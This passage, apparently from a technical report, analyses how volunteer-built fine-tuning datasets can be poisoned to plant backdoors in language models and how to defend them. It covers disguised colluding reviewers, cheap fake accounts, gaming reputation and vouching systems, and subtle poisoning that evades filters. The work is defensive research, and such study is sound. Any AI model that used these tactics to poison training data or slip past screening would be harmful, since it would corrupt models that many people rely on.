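where ℓ is the number of reviews per example and σ² is slightly more than 3 if everyone reviews many examples. The quality of the crowd, q, is the average of (2p − 1)² over reviewers who are right with probability p. With three reviews per example, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, even for perfect reviewers. Guaranteeing 1 per cent error would take about 64 reviews of every example. The bound is clearly loose, since one perfect reviewer would be enough.

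Its assumptions are a bigger concern for a community dataset. The proof requires reviewers to make independent errors, to be equally reliable on every example, and to be right more than half the time on average. Reviewers who collude don't make independent errors, and those who lie only about certain examples aren't equally reliable on all of them.

Even a crude attacker can score well as a reviewer, because poison is rare. If 2 per cent of submissions are poisoned, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time. Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate error rate for bad examples, which should eventually expose this reviewer. But if 1,000 contributors share the work of reviewing 50,000 examples three times each, each contributor does 150 reviews, of which only about three would involve poisoned examples.

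Both methods also depend on honest reviewers recognising poisoned examples. If most of them miss one, the methods count it as good and lower the score of any reviewer who caught it.

### Reviewers who lie only when it matters

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) simulated malicious raters who agreed with the majority where they had little chance of changing the result and lied elsewhere. The study added their labels to real ones from paid workers and combined them all with Dawid and Skene's method. In one dataset, 64 honest workers had judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. Two malicious raters, 3 per cent of the total, changed more than 10 per cent of the results by labelling 250 photographs each. When 27 per cent of the raters were malicious, nearly half the results changed.

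The method gave these malicious raters high reliability scores. Raters who simply contradicted every result got low scores and had little effect. Extra labels greatly reduced the influence of the disguised raters, who changed at most about 2 per cent of the results in a dataset of tweets with 20 labels each.

The attackers in the main experiments knew every honest label, which volunteers normally wouldn't. Miao and colleagues found that attackers could still disguise themselves when they knew the honest labels for only 30 per cent of the items, though they changed fewer results.

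*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods of combining raters' answers and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the attackers' strategy. When some raters always lied, accuracy under majority voting fell almost in proportion to the number of liars. The methods of Dawid and Skene and of Karger and colleagues resisted small numbers of liars better, but collapsed once 40 to 50 per cent of raters were malicious.

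When the malicious raters lied only about chosen items, overall accuracy rose because they answered everything else correctly. But on the chosen items, Dawid and Skene's method was one of the two most affected. Someone planting a backdoor needs to lie only about their accomplices' poisoned examples, which they can approve while reviewing everyone else's work honestly.

Numerical scores may be riskier than votes, because one person can submit an extreme value. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) reports an attack on a task in which ten people rated each document on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10 per cent of raters were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69, even though the method for combining ratings weighted raters by reliability.

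Some methods target collusion directly. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) describes one that examines how raters' answers vary together and can give colluders negative skill scores. With up to 40 of 80 raters colluding, its error nearly always stayed below 0.2. But those colluders gave identical answers to every question, which leaves a much more obvious pattern than reviewers would leave by colluding on only a handful of examples.

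### Gold questions

A maintainer can also test reviewers with gold questions, whose correct answers are known, mixed in with ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or about 12 for 150 reviews.

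Suppose all 12 examples that a reviewer checks are poisoned ones written by the maintainer. An honest reviewer who catches half of them on average has a 1 in 4,096 chance of approving all 12, so anyone who approves them all is almost certainly careless or malicious. If honest reviewers catch only one in five, 7 per cent of them will approve all 12. Among 980 honest contributors, that is nearly 70 people whom the project might wrongly exclude.

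Open-ended writing tasks make poor gold questions because many answers can be equally good. Votes between two answers work better, provided one answer is clearly superior. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select such pairs for language-model preference data, but notes that colluding annotators can undermine gold questions.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, measured how many questions colluding workers could skip. Gold questions are expensive to write, so projects reuse them, and workers who compare the questions they receive can notice which ones recur. The researchers replayed logs of two real paid jobs as if every worker had done this. In the job with 336 workers, the colluders could eventually have skipped eight in ten questions while staying above the 70 per cent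 pass mark, provided there were few gold questions or few answers per ordinary question. In the other job, with 230 workers, they could have skipped about half.

Larger sets of gold questions slowed the colluders down. Checco and colleagues estimated that colluders would save almost no time if they made up only 10 per cent of workers. A project with few malicious reviewers therefore faces little risk from this particular trick.

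Gold questions are good at finding lazy or indiscriminate reviewers, but a perfect score is little evidence that a reviewer isn't helping to plant a backdoor. The maintainer can't put the attackers' trigger into a gold question without knowing what it is. A malicious reviewer can therefore answer every gold question honestly, reject everybody else's suspicious examples, and approve only the suspicious ones that contain the trigger.

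### When most reviewers are malicious

Models of reviewer reliability fail when malicious reviewers approach a majority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that a maintainer who personally rates some examples can still select good ones in that case, even if the malicious reviewers collude and know how the honest reviewers behave.

The theorem concerns n reviewers, of whom a share h is reliable, and m examples, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. The maintainer wants to keep the best fraction β of the examples, and accepts a selection whose average quality is at most ε below the average of the true best fraction β.

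The project assigns examples to reviewers at random and collects their ratings in a table Ã, with one row per reviewer, one column per example and zeros for missing ratings. The maintainer rates a random sample of examples only after the reviewers have finished, so that attackers can't adapt to those ratings.

Nearly all of the table is empty, and two reviewers will seldom have rated the same example, so comparing them in pairs is hopeless. The algorithm instead fills in a second table, M, which estimates the examples each reviewer would place in the top fraction β. It chooses M to maximise

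Σ Ã_ij M_ij

while keeping every entry between 0 and 1, the sum of each row at or below βm, and

‖M‖_* ≤ (2 / (hε)) · √(hβnm).

The nuclear norm, on the left, is small when a few basic patterns can build all the rows. Reliable reviewers broadly agree on what is good, so their rows are similar. Limiting the norm forces reviewers who agree with each other to share a pattern, so one person's ratings help fill the gaps in another's row. The limit on each row's sum prevents a spammer from gaining influence by rating half the dataset as excellent when only a tenth of it is.

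The algorithm then scores each row higher if it selects examples that the maintainer rated highly. It keeps the hn rows with the best scores and averages those rows, which gives every example a number between 0 and 1. It draws a set of at most βm examples using these numbers as probabilities. If the set does noticeably worse than the averages on a second batch of the maintainer's ratings, the algorithm draws again.

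The maintainer's ratings help identify the honest group when attackers are in the majority, as trusted examples do in Charikar and colleagues' approach. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 reviewers are reliable. The other 800 can form four groups of 200, each copying the honest group's pattern of ratings but applying it to different examples. The table then contains five equally consistent groups, and the honest one can be identified only from the maintainer's ratings.

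Leaving out constants and logarithms, the maintainer needs to rate about

1 / (βε²)

examples, however large the dataset is. To keep the best half of the example dataset with ε = 0.1, that is 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 ratings, perhaps a day's work. But if every example is either good or worthless, an average shortfall of 0.1 allows 2,500 bad examples among the 25,000 selected, far more than a typical backdoor needs.

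Limiting the dataset to 100 bad examples requires ε = 0.004, which raises the maintainer's share of the work to 125,000 ratings. Reading all 50,000 examples in the dataset would be quicker. With these formulas, reading everything is less work if the maintainer wants fewer than about 160 bad examples.

The reviewers' workload is worse. Each of them has to provide about

(m / n) / (βh³ε⁴)

ratings. With 900 reliable reviewers out of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 1.4 million ratings per person, again without constants, for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number can probably come down. For now, the theorem shows that a malicious majority of reviewers need not be fatal, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure for a dataset of this size.

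Missed poison also weakens the guarantee. In its general form, the theorem allows a shortfall of (L + 1)ε, where L is the true gap between good and bad examples divided by the gap in reliable reviewers' average ratings. If these reviewers approve every good example but catch only half the poisoned ones, L is 2. If they catch only a fifth, L is 5, and ε = 0.1 permits 15,000 bad examples among 25,000. If they can't recognise some kind of poison at all, the theorem gives no useful guarantee against it.

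### Spot checks

The maintainer can skip the voting and read a random sample of accepted examples. Suppose each example has a chance s of being checked, the checker recognises poison with probability c, and one account has b poisoned examples. The chance of catching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − sc)^b.

Checking 5 per cent of the example dataset means reading 2,500 examples, which takes about 83 hours at two minutes each. An account that submitted 100 poisoned examples has a 99 per cent chance of being caught if the maintainer recognises every poisoned example they read, and a 63 per cent chance if they recognise only one in five. If an account submitted only one poisoned example, the maintainer has a 5 per cent chance of reading it.

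Spot checks are therefore much better at removing an attack concentrated in a few accounts than one spread across many. The table shows what happens to 100 poisoned examples if the maintainer deletes everything from an account after finding one poisoned example there.

| Accounts | Poisoned examples each | Left on average, perfect checks | Left on average, checks that catch one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
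| 1 | 100 | 0.6 | 37 |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 61 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 99 |

The chance of finding at least one poisoned example is the same in every row, 99 per cent with perfect checks and 63 per cent with weak ones. Spreading an attack across more accounts therefore makes it harder to remove but no harder to discover. If 100 accounts are involved, deleting the one that was caught removes very little of the attack. It makes more sense for a maintainer to treat the find as a sample of a larger attack and search the whole dataset for similar examples, which automated filters can help with.

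Spreading also costs the attacker something, because identity checks may make 100 accounts hard to obtain.

The 63 per cent figure is optimistic, because a maintainer who misses one poisoned example will probably miss others in the same style. If missing one meant missing them all, the chance of exposure would be only about 20 per cent, no matter how many examples the maintainer read. Reading several examples from the same account together could help, since a phrase that looks harmless once may look odd when it is repeated.

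When a few people supply much of the data, checking a percentage of each account's examples is better than checking a fixed number. If the busiest contributor poisons 100 of their 2,500 examples, five random checks have an 18 per cent chance of including a poisoned one. Checking 5 per cent means reading 125 examples, which raises that chance to 99 per cent.

When maintainers find a poisoned example, they can also check who approved it, but the approval is weak evidence that the reviewer is malicious. Suppose 2 per cent of reviewers are malicious and always approve their accomplices' poison, while honest reviewers miss half of it. Someone who approved one poisoned example then has only a 4 per cent chance of being malicious. Malice becomes more likely than honest error only after six such approvals, or 18 if honest reviewers catch just one in five poisoned examples. A project that banned reviewers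 after one or two bad approvals would mostly ban honest people.

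## Reputation, vouching and identity checks

Spreading an attack across 100 accounts makes it much harder to remove, and 100 accounts can cost as little as $10. The limits from learning theory assume that each contributor has one account, but a maintainer sees only accounts and has to treat each one as a different person. When fifty models vote 40 to 10, the result is guaranteed to withstand any 14 malicious contributors, but the guarantee doesn't cover one person with 15 accounts.

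*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that if each attacker can hold g accounts, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of malicious accounts tolerates only a fraction φ/g of malicious people. With ten accounts per attacker, a median that withstands 499 malicious accounts out of 1,000 can withstand only 49 attackers.

Extra accounts help an attacker most against methods that give every contributor equal weight. Weighting contributors by how much data they supplied removes that advantage but lets anyone who supplies a lot of data dominate, so a maintainer who can't tell which accounts belong to the same person has to accept one of these weaknesses.

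### Why a project can't settle identity by itself

Douceur considers three ways to learn whether two accounts belong to different people: ask a trusted authority, test the accounts directly, or rely on accounts that the system has already accepted.

A direct test of whether accounts belong to different people has to require something one person couldn't do twice at once, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the poorest honest participant can pass as ten people. The tests also have to be simultaneous, because otherwise an attacker can pass them one after another with the same computer or in the same evening. Volunteers join a dataset over months, so a puzzle at sign-up slows an attacker down but doesn't limit how many accounts they can create.

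Vouching has a similar problem. If a project admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three malicious members can admit as many fake accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker can get many accounts admitted if members check newcomers at different times, by introducing themselves to each group of three members under a different name. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get 333 accounts this way, each sincerely vouched for by three people.

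Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can rule out the attack under realistic conditions. Many systems rely on one implicitly. Aya's users signed in with a Discord or Google account, so the project relied on those two companies for its protection against fake contributors.

### What extra accounts cost

Many sites ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, and vendors sell these confirmations in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of their daily price in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the price of a confirmation averaged $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. Discord was among the platforms with the largest stocks of fake accounts for sale.

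Suppose the example dataset's 1,000 contributors are all honest and an attacker adds x accounts. The attacker's share of the accounts is x / (1,000 + x), so the attacker needs 1,000s / (1 − s) accounts to reach a share s.

| Share of accounts | Accounts to add | Cost at UK price | At US price | At Japanese price | Examples at 50 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | $1.10 | $2.86 | $54 | 550 |
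| 10% | 112 | $11 | $29 | $552 | 5,600 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $100 | $260 | $4,930 | 50,000 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone confirmations worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Even if only 21 per cent of confirmations worked and the buyer paid for every failure, 1,000 US accounts would cost about $1,240. These prices are for large commercial platforms, but one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a small project that used phone checks would probably get little more protection from them than large platforms do.

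Writing the examples by hand used to cost far more than buying the accounts. At five minutes each, 50,000 examples take more than 4,000 hours. Language models have removed most of that cost, and a simple backdoor never needed that many examples. If each account submits 50 examples, 100 poisoned examples require two accounts, which cost 20 cents in total at the UK price.

### Why counting endorsements fails

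If accounts are easy to create, a project might trust only those with a good reputation. Each endorsement can be drawn as an arrow from one account to another, and a reputation function turns these arrows into scores. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' names. A count of up-votes is symmetric, as is the basic version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

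Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric function can stop attackers from using fake accounts to climb the ranking, unless it gives everybody the same score. The attacker builds a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts and joins it to the real one at their own account. The fake copy of the top-ranked member then has the same pattern of arrows around it as the real member, so a symmetric function has to give both the same score. Loiseau (2016) states in *Network Economics* that the theorem holds even if an attacker may add only one account.

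A participant can raise their own PageRank score by opening a fake account. PageRank scores people by how often a random walk along endorsements visits them. Suppose Ann endorses Ben and Cat, Ben endorses Cat, and Cat endorses Ann. The walk spends 40 per cent of its time on Ann, 20 per cent on Ben and 40 per cent on Cat. Ben then withdraws the endorsement of Cat, opens a fake account, and has the two accounts endorse each other. Once the walk reaches Ben, it never leaves those two accounts, so each ends up with half the visits. The real PageRank sometimes jumps to a random account, which lets the walk escape, but a jump can also land on a fake account.

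A large enough group of fake reviewers can distort a leaderboard of up-votes, as well as methods that judge reviewers by how well they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene's method, for example, treats all reviewers alike at the start, so fake reviewers who agree among themselves can look like the reliable majority if there are enough of them.

### Trust that starts from chosen people

Reputation systems can fall outside the theorem by giving some accounts a special position. Advogato, a website for free-software developers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, gave this position to a seed of a few accounts that its operator chose. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes how trust spread from the seed.

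Members certified others whom they considered competent and trustworthy. Each account had a capacity that shrank with its distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) lists capacities of 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away and 50 for accounts three steps away. Trust flowed outwards along the certifications. Each account that received any trust kept one unit and could pass on the rest, up to its capacity. The software calculated the largest possible total flow and accepted every account that kept a unit.

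Trust can reach a fake account only through an honest member who certified one. If C is the set of members who made that mistake and c_x is the capacity of member x, the site accepts at most

Σ (c_x − 1), summed over the members x in C,

fake accounts. If two members three steps from the seed certify a fake account, at most 98 get in, whether the attacker opens a hundred or a million. One careless member next to the seed could let in 199.

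Ruderman found a way around this limit. In a network with capacities of 400, 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 at successive distances from the seed, an attacker who fools one member with capacity 400 and 400 distant members with capacity 1 should get at most 399 fake accounts accepted. But a fake account that the first member certified can certify the 400 distant members. This brings them closer to the seed, which raises their capacity to 25 each and the limit to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

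Advogato had over 1,000 active accounts after about 18 months, and Levien reports very little spam or trolling. That is encouraging, but Levien created the site, and it may never have faced a serious attack. More worryingly, Ruderman describes a fake account called "rms", whose owner claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Members certified it at the highest level 288 times, including one who was fairly sure it was not Stallman's but wanted to honour him anyway. The mathematics depended on few honest members making such mistakes.

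EigenTrust, a system for file-sharing networks, also starts from trusted accounts, but gives each account a score. It repeats

x ← (1 − β) T x + β p,

where x holds everyone's scores, T records how each member divides their trust among others, and p divides the starting trust among the pre-trusted accounts. This amounts to a random walk that returns to a pre-trusted account with probability β at each step. Ruderman proves a limit for PageRank when it starts from a seed, and the same argument applies to EigenTrust. The fake accounts' total score is at most (1/β − 1) times the score that the fooled members had before the attack. With β at 0.2 and fooled members who held 1 per cent of the total, the fake accounts get at most 4 per cent, however many there are.

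Limiting each fake account's reputation score doesn't necessarily limit the harm an attacker can do. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) shows that when scores come from the maximum flow of trust, no fake account can score higher than the attacker's own, but the fake accounts' combined score can still grow without limit. If a dataset let every account above some score submit 50 examples, an attacker with a hundred such accounts could submit 5,000.

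The maintainer could instead divide a fixed quota of examples in proportion to score. With a quota of 50,000, a 4 per cent share is 2,000 examples, enough for most of the backdoors in the experiments. Fake accounts would stay below 100 examples only if they held less than 0.2 per cent of the total score. With β at 0.2, this is no longer guaranteed once the fooled members hold 0.05 per cent of the total, half of an average contributor's score.

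### Limits on links to fake accounts

SybilGuard and its successors use the structure of a social network to limit fake accounts. An attacker can create any number of accounts and links among them, but needs a real person's cooperation for every link between a fake account and an honest one. If there are few such links, the fake accounts form a cluster only weakly connected to the rest of the network. SybilGuard traces random routes through the network from an existing member and from the newcomer, and accepts the newcomer if the routes cross. A route from an honest member seldom enters the fake cluster because few links lead there.

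The guarantees limit the number of fake accounts for each link between an honest and a fake account. SybilLimit, a later version, lets in 10 to 30 per link in a system of a million users. SumUp, which collects votes, lets through about one fake vote per link and reduces the influence of people who repeatedly vote badly. The fake Stallman account had 288 such links. At these rates, it could have brought in at least 2,880 fake accounts under SybilLimit and about 288 fake votes under SumUp.

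Volunteers for a dataset often don't know one another, and this is a bigger obstacle than the rates. Without a dense network of real acquaintances, an honest newcomer looks as isolated as a fake one. Aya's only Zulu contributor, for example, might have had no link to anyone else in the project.

### Influence that has to be earned

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007, needs neither a seed nor an honest majority. It applies to recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like an item. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes how it works for one target user.

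When a rater rates an item, the system updates its prediction of how a target user will rate it. If the target later rates the item, the system checks whether the rater's change made the prediction more or less accurate. The rater earns credit for changes that improved it. On the next item, the system limits the rater's influence so that they can do no more harm than their credit so far plus c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total harm it should allow. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of net harm, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total.

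If n is 1,000 and c is 1, a newcomer can increase the total error by at most 0.001. Someone whose ratings have already reduced the error by 0.5 can increase it by up to 0.501 on the next item, but their net effect is still an increase of at most 0.001.

This protection makes the system ignore some of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows only with log(n/c). When c is 1, protecting against a million accounts therefore loses about twice as much information as protecting against a thousand. They also prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order. To withstand an unlimited number of accounts, a system would have to ignore every honest rater completely.

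This guarantee fits a fine-tuning dataset badly for two reasons. It depends on later evidence of which contributions were good, but a maintainer may never learn that an example was poisoned, so an attacker could earn credit for the poison itself. It also limits only net harm. In recommendations, an earlier helpful rating can offset a misleading one, but a thousand good answers don't offset a backdoor. Resnick and Sami also point out that the limiter measures only a rating's immediate effect, so an attacker could use one rating to distort later predictions.

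*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. The guarantee holds separately for every group of honest users, even if the groups want incompatible things. This could help minority languages, but the guarantee may not carry over to a community dataset, because the protocol helps each user decide whom to deal with, while a community dataset usually trains one model for everyone.

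None of these works tests its scheme on a fine-tuning dataset. Levien's evidence comes from a developers' website, the influence limiter was designed for recommendations, and Stannat and colleagues study people who do work for one another in file-sharing networks. The arithmetic about accounts in these works also applies to a dataset, but it is unclear whether real contributors would supply useful endorsements.

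### Patience and the xz backdoor

Reputation can deter someone in a hurry, but an attacker who behaves well for long enough earns the same trust as an honest person. This happened in xz Utils, a compression program that most versions of Linux include. An account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. In 2022 several other accounts, which probably belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed the program's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions with a backdoor that could have let the attacker take control of computers through their remote login service.

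Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Collin's trust in Jia Tan was reasonable on the evidence, since Jia Tan had done useful work for more than two years. A reputation system would have given the account a high score for the same reason.

Jia Tan's case alone can't show how common such patience is, and an attack on widely used software offers an unusually large reward. Poisoning a dataset also takes much less trust. Jia Tan needed permission to publish releases, but an attacker may need only ordinary submission rights to add 100 poisoned examples.

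Attackers can also manufacture a good record. If a system scores Wikipedia editors by how long their text survives, an attacker can delete an article with one account and promptly restore it with another. The second account gains reputation as later editors keep the restored text. In a dataset that rewards corrections, an attacker could submit obviously bad answers from one account and fix them from another.

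Others buy their reputation. Resnick and Sami mention a side market where people paid to have users of Digg, a news-sharing site, rate their articles highly. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop that offers "high trust" Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300. A contributor's good record is therefore weak evidence about who controls the account today.

### Trust should cost more than the harm it allows

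A maintainer can make a patient attacker do more work by limiting how quickly contributors gain privileges. Suppose all examples from new contributors get careful review, and an account that has supplied h good examples may then add u examples with only light review. The work an attacker must do to submit 100 examples under light review depends on the rule and on how many accounts they divide the work among.

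| Rule | Good examples needed with 1 account | With 10 accounts | With 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = h²/100 | 100 | 320 | 1,000 |
| u = h/20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| u = √h | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under the first rule, the number of examples an account can add with light review grows faster and faster as it contributes good ones, which favors a patient attacker. After 1,000 good examples, one account could add 10,000 with light review. Under the square-root rule, that number grows more and more slowly, which tightly limits a single account, but an attacker can avoid nearly all of the work by splitting the attack among 100 accounts. Under the middle rule, splitting makes no difference, and the attacker always has to supply 20 good examples for each lightly reviewed one.

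The middle rule suits a project that can't verify identities. Under it, newcomers start with no privileges and gain them slowly, in proportion to their good work. Even a small starting allowance would be dangerous, because an attacker with 20 new accounts could turn an allowance of five examples per account into 100 examples. The project can also cap each account, as long as the cap never makes a new account more valuable than an old one.

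Most projects promote people in jumps rather than gradually. Jia Tan went from sending patches that someone else checked to publishing releases, which greatly increased the harm the account could do. A dataset contributor's power jumps in a similar way when they become a moderator or gain the right to approve other people's work. Requiring two people to agree on moderation and approval decisions would limit the harm one promotion makes possible, provided the two accounts don't belong to the same person.

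All of these rules depend on reviewers recognising bad examples during careful review. If they catch only one poisoned example in five, an attacker can build a reputation with examples that are already poisoned.

### Vouching in open-source projects

Open-source projects have recently revived vouching to deal with low-quality submissions rather than patient spies. Language models made it easy to send plausible but worthless code, which maintainers then had to read. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a system that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto created in response. In projects that use it, people can't contribute until someone vouches for them. Existing contributors can vouch for newcomers in a comment, or "denounce" someone to block them. Each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

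Vouch keeps its approved and blocked contributors in a simple list. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists and check whether another project already trusts a newcomer. This saves honest people from having to prove themselves repeatedly, but Jia Tan would also have passed easily, and sharing lists spreads such mistakes. If each of 20 projects independently has a 1 per cent chance of vouching for a particular attacker, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent, and the others may then accept the attacker too.

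There is little public evidence about Vouch's results. It should work well against strangers who send machine-written code to dozens of projects, because it removes the benefit of sending more. For a deliberate attacker, it mainly adds the work of befriending one contributor. If new members can vouch for others, Douceur's argument about malicious vouching applies, and the first fake account can admit the rest.

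Maintainers could reduce that risk by holding members responsible for the people they vouch for. If they find poisoned data from one account, they could search the data of everyone else the same member vouched for and suspend that member's right to vouch. Ruderman mentions a similar practice at Google, which reportedly penalises sites that link to known spam. But members may then refuse to vouch for anyone they don't know well. That would probably have been workable for Super-NaturalInstructions, which had 88 contributors from research and teaching. OpenAssistant, which had more than 13,500 volunteers, would have lost many honest people who knew nobody in the project.

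### Proof of identity and personhood

Certification by an authority is the standard answer to Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half the papers on the problem either recommended certification or described the attack without offering a solution. The survey calls certification the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but this requires the authority to ensure that each person gets exactly one identity.

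Phone numbers fall well short of that. A fake account costs about fifty times as much in Japan as in the UK, and the University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and rules requiring photo identification. But these prices protect a project only if it refuses numbers from cheaper countries, which would exclude most of an international dataset's volunteers.

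Checking passports or other official documents would make fake accounts even harder to create, but it would also exclude honest contributors who have no suitable documents and deter those who don't want their name attached to what they write about politics or health. The project would also have to protect the documents from theft. Compar:IA's developers considered even requiring an ordinary account too much of a barrier.

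Personhood credentials are meant to avoid some of these problems. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives them one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one it is. Each website receives a different pseudonym for the holder, which stays the same whenever they return, so they can't open a second account there. The people running a dataset would get one stable identifier per contributor without learning anyone's name.

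The scheme still excludes people who can't reach an issuer or don't trust it, and a careless or corrupt issuer could issue credentials to people who don't exist. A personhood credential shows that a person obtained it, but that person may have rented or sold access to someone else. DomainTools found a wholesaler of TikTok accounts offering some that had apparently passed China's real-name check.

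How much these checks help depends on the attack. To control half of the accounts in the example dataset, an attacker would have to recruit or pay 1,000 real people instead of spending $100 on phone confirmations, which makes the guarantees for medians and majority votes much more believable. But a simple backdoor may need only two people with 50 examples each, and an attacker can probably find one accomplice. Identity checks do more against backdoors when the project also caps contributions. With a cap of 10 examples per person, an attacker needs ten people to add 100 poisoned examples. Without identity checks, the attacker would only have to buy ten accounts.

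## Screening the collected data and testing the trained model

Identity checks can't stop a few real people from working together, so the maintainer still has to look for poison among the examples that reviewers accepted. Some automated filters can score all 50,000 examples in the example dataset in under an hour, but someone then has to read whatever they flag. At two minutes per example, a filter that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest examples leaves 83 hours of reading. If the dataset contains 100 poisoned examples and the filter catches them all, 96 per cent of the flagged examples will be honest.

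### Repeated text and unusual words

The easiest check is to search for near-duplicates and for words that appear unusually often. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that compares word counts in a suspect dataset with those in a trusted one. It caught every poisoned example in an attack triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick", and wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the examples in a clean dataset.

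The same filter failed against a subtler attack, flagging 4 to 5 per cent of the poisoned examples, about as many as it would flag in clean data. In one version of the attack, the researchers told a model to love the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and deleted every answer that hinted at the country. One surviving answer, to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, was "59°". Models trained on the surviving answers often named the United Kingdom when asked about their favourites.

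A few volunteers probably couldn't carry out this attack. In most of the experiments, all the training data was poisoned, and the attack's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But the result shows that text can change a model's preferences without containing anything a word search could find.

### Examples the model finds surprising

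Loss measures how badly a model predicts an example's answer. A text that an attacker has mislabelled should have a high loss, because the model should predict a different label. In 2023, Wan and colleagues tested whether loss could be used to filter a training set with 100 mislabelled examples. They trained a model for two passes, ranked the examples by loss and removed the 6.3 per cent with the highest loss, which included half of the mislabelled examples. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time instead of 92.8 per cent, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3 per cent.

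Screening worked much better before fine-tuning. When the researchers ranked the examples with a model that had not yet been fine-tuned, they would have had to discard 22.4 per cent of the data to remove half of the poison. After six passes of fine-tuning, when the model had learned the poison too, they would have had to discard 53.2 per cent.

Wu and colleagues retested the idea in 2026, and it failed. In two of their three tasks, practically every poisoned answer had a lower loss than the clean ones, perhaps because the attack repeated similar answers, which the model learned quickly. A related filter for unpredictable wording in the prompts caught at most 2.8 per cent of the poison while flagging 5 per cent of clean examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing low-scoring examples might work better. However, a maintainer doesn't know in advance which end of the ranking contains the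 poison, and removing both ends would discard twice as much clean data.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks malicious. The judge that Draganov and colleagues used caught all the "BadMagick" examples but wrongly flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset. It caught at most 1.2 per cent of the subtle poison, and at most 5.8 per cent even when the researchers explained how the attack worked and what it promoted. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened some of the attacks but did not reliably stop them.

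Judges also did poorly at detecting poison meant for a crowdsourced dataset. The attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* makes a model repeat questions that other contributors submitted. About 2 per cent of the examples were poisoned. The judge caught 4.1 per cent of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is roughly the share that random guessing would give.

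### How an example would change the model

Some newer filters ignore the wording of an example and examine its gradient. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, break each gradient of the model's last layer into directions and measure the strength σ of the 16 strongest. With p_j as direction j's share of the total strength, an example's score is

−(Σ p_j log p_j) / log 16.

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The researchers argue that a poisoned example's gradient spreads over more directions because the example has to teach the model both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger.

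This filter caught every poisoned example on four question-answering datasets, at poison shares from 1 to 90 per cent. Judging by the published scores, at a poison share of 10 per cent it wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of honest examples on three of the datasets, but 8 to 10 per cent on the fourth. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, screening the example dataset would take 17 to 42 minutes. But every poisoned answer in these tests invited the reader to click the same malicious link, so the results don't show that the filter would catch slanted opinions in varied wording.

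In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) score training examples by how closely their gradients align with those of answers the maintainer doesn't want. They tested this on the insecure code that makes models give hostile answers to unrelated questions. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

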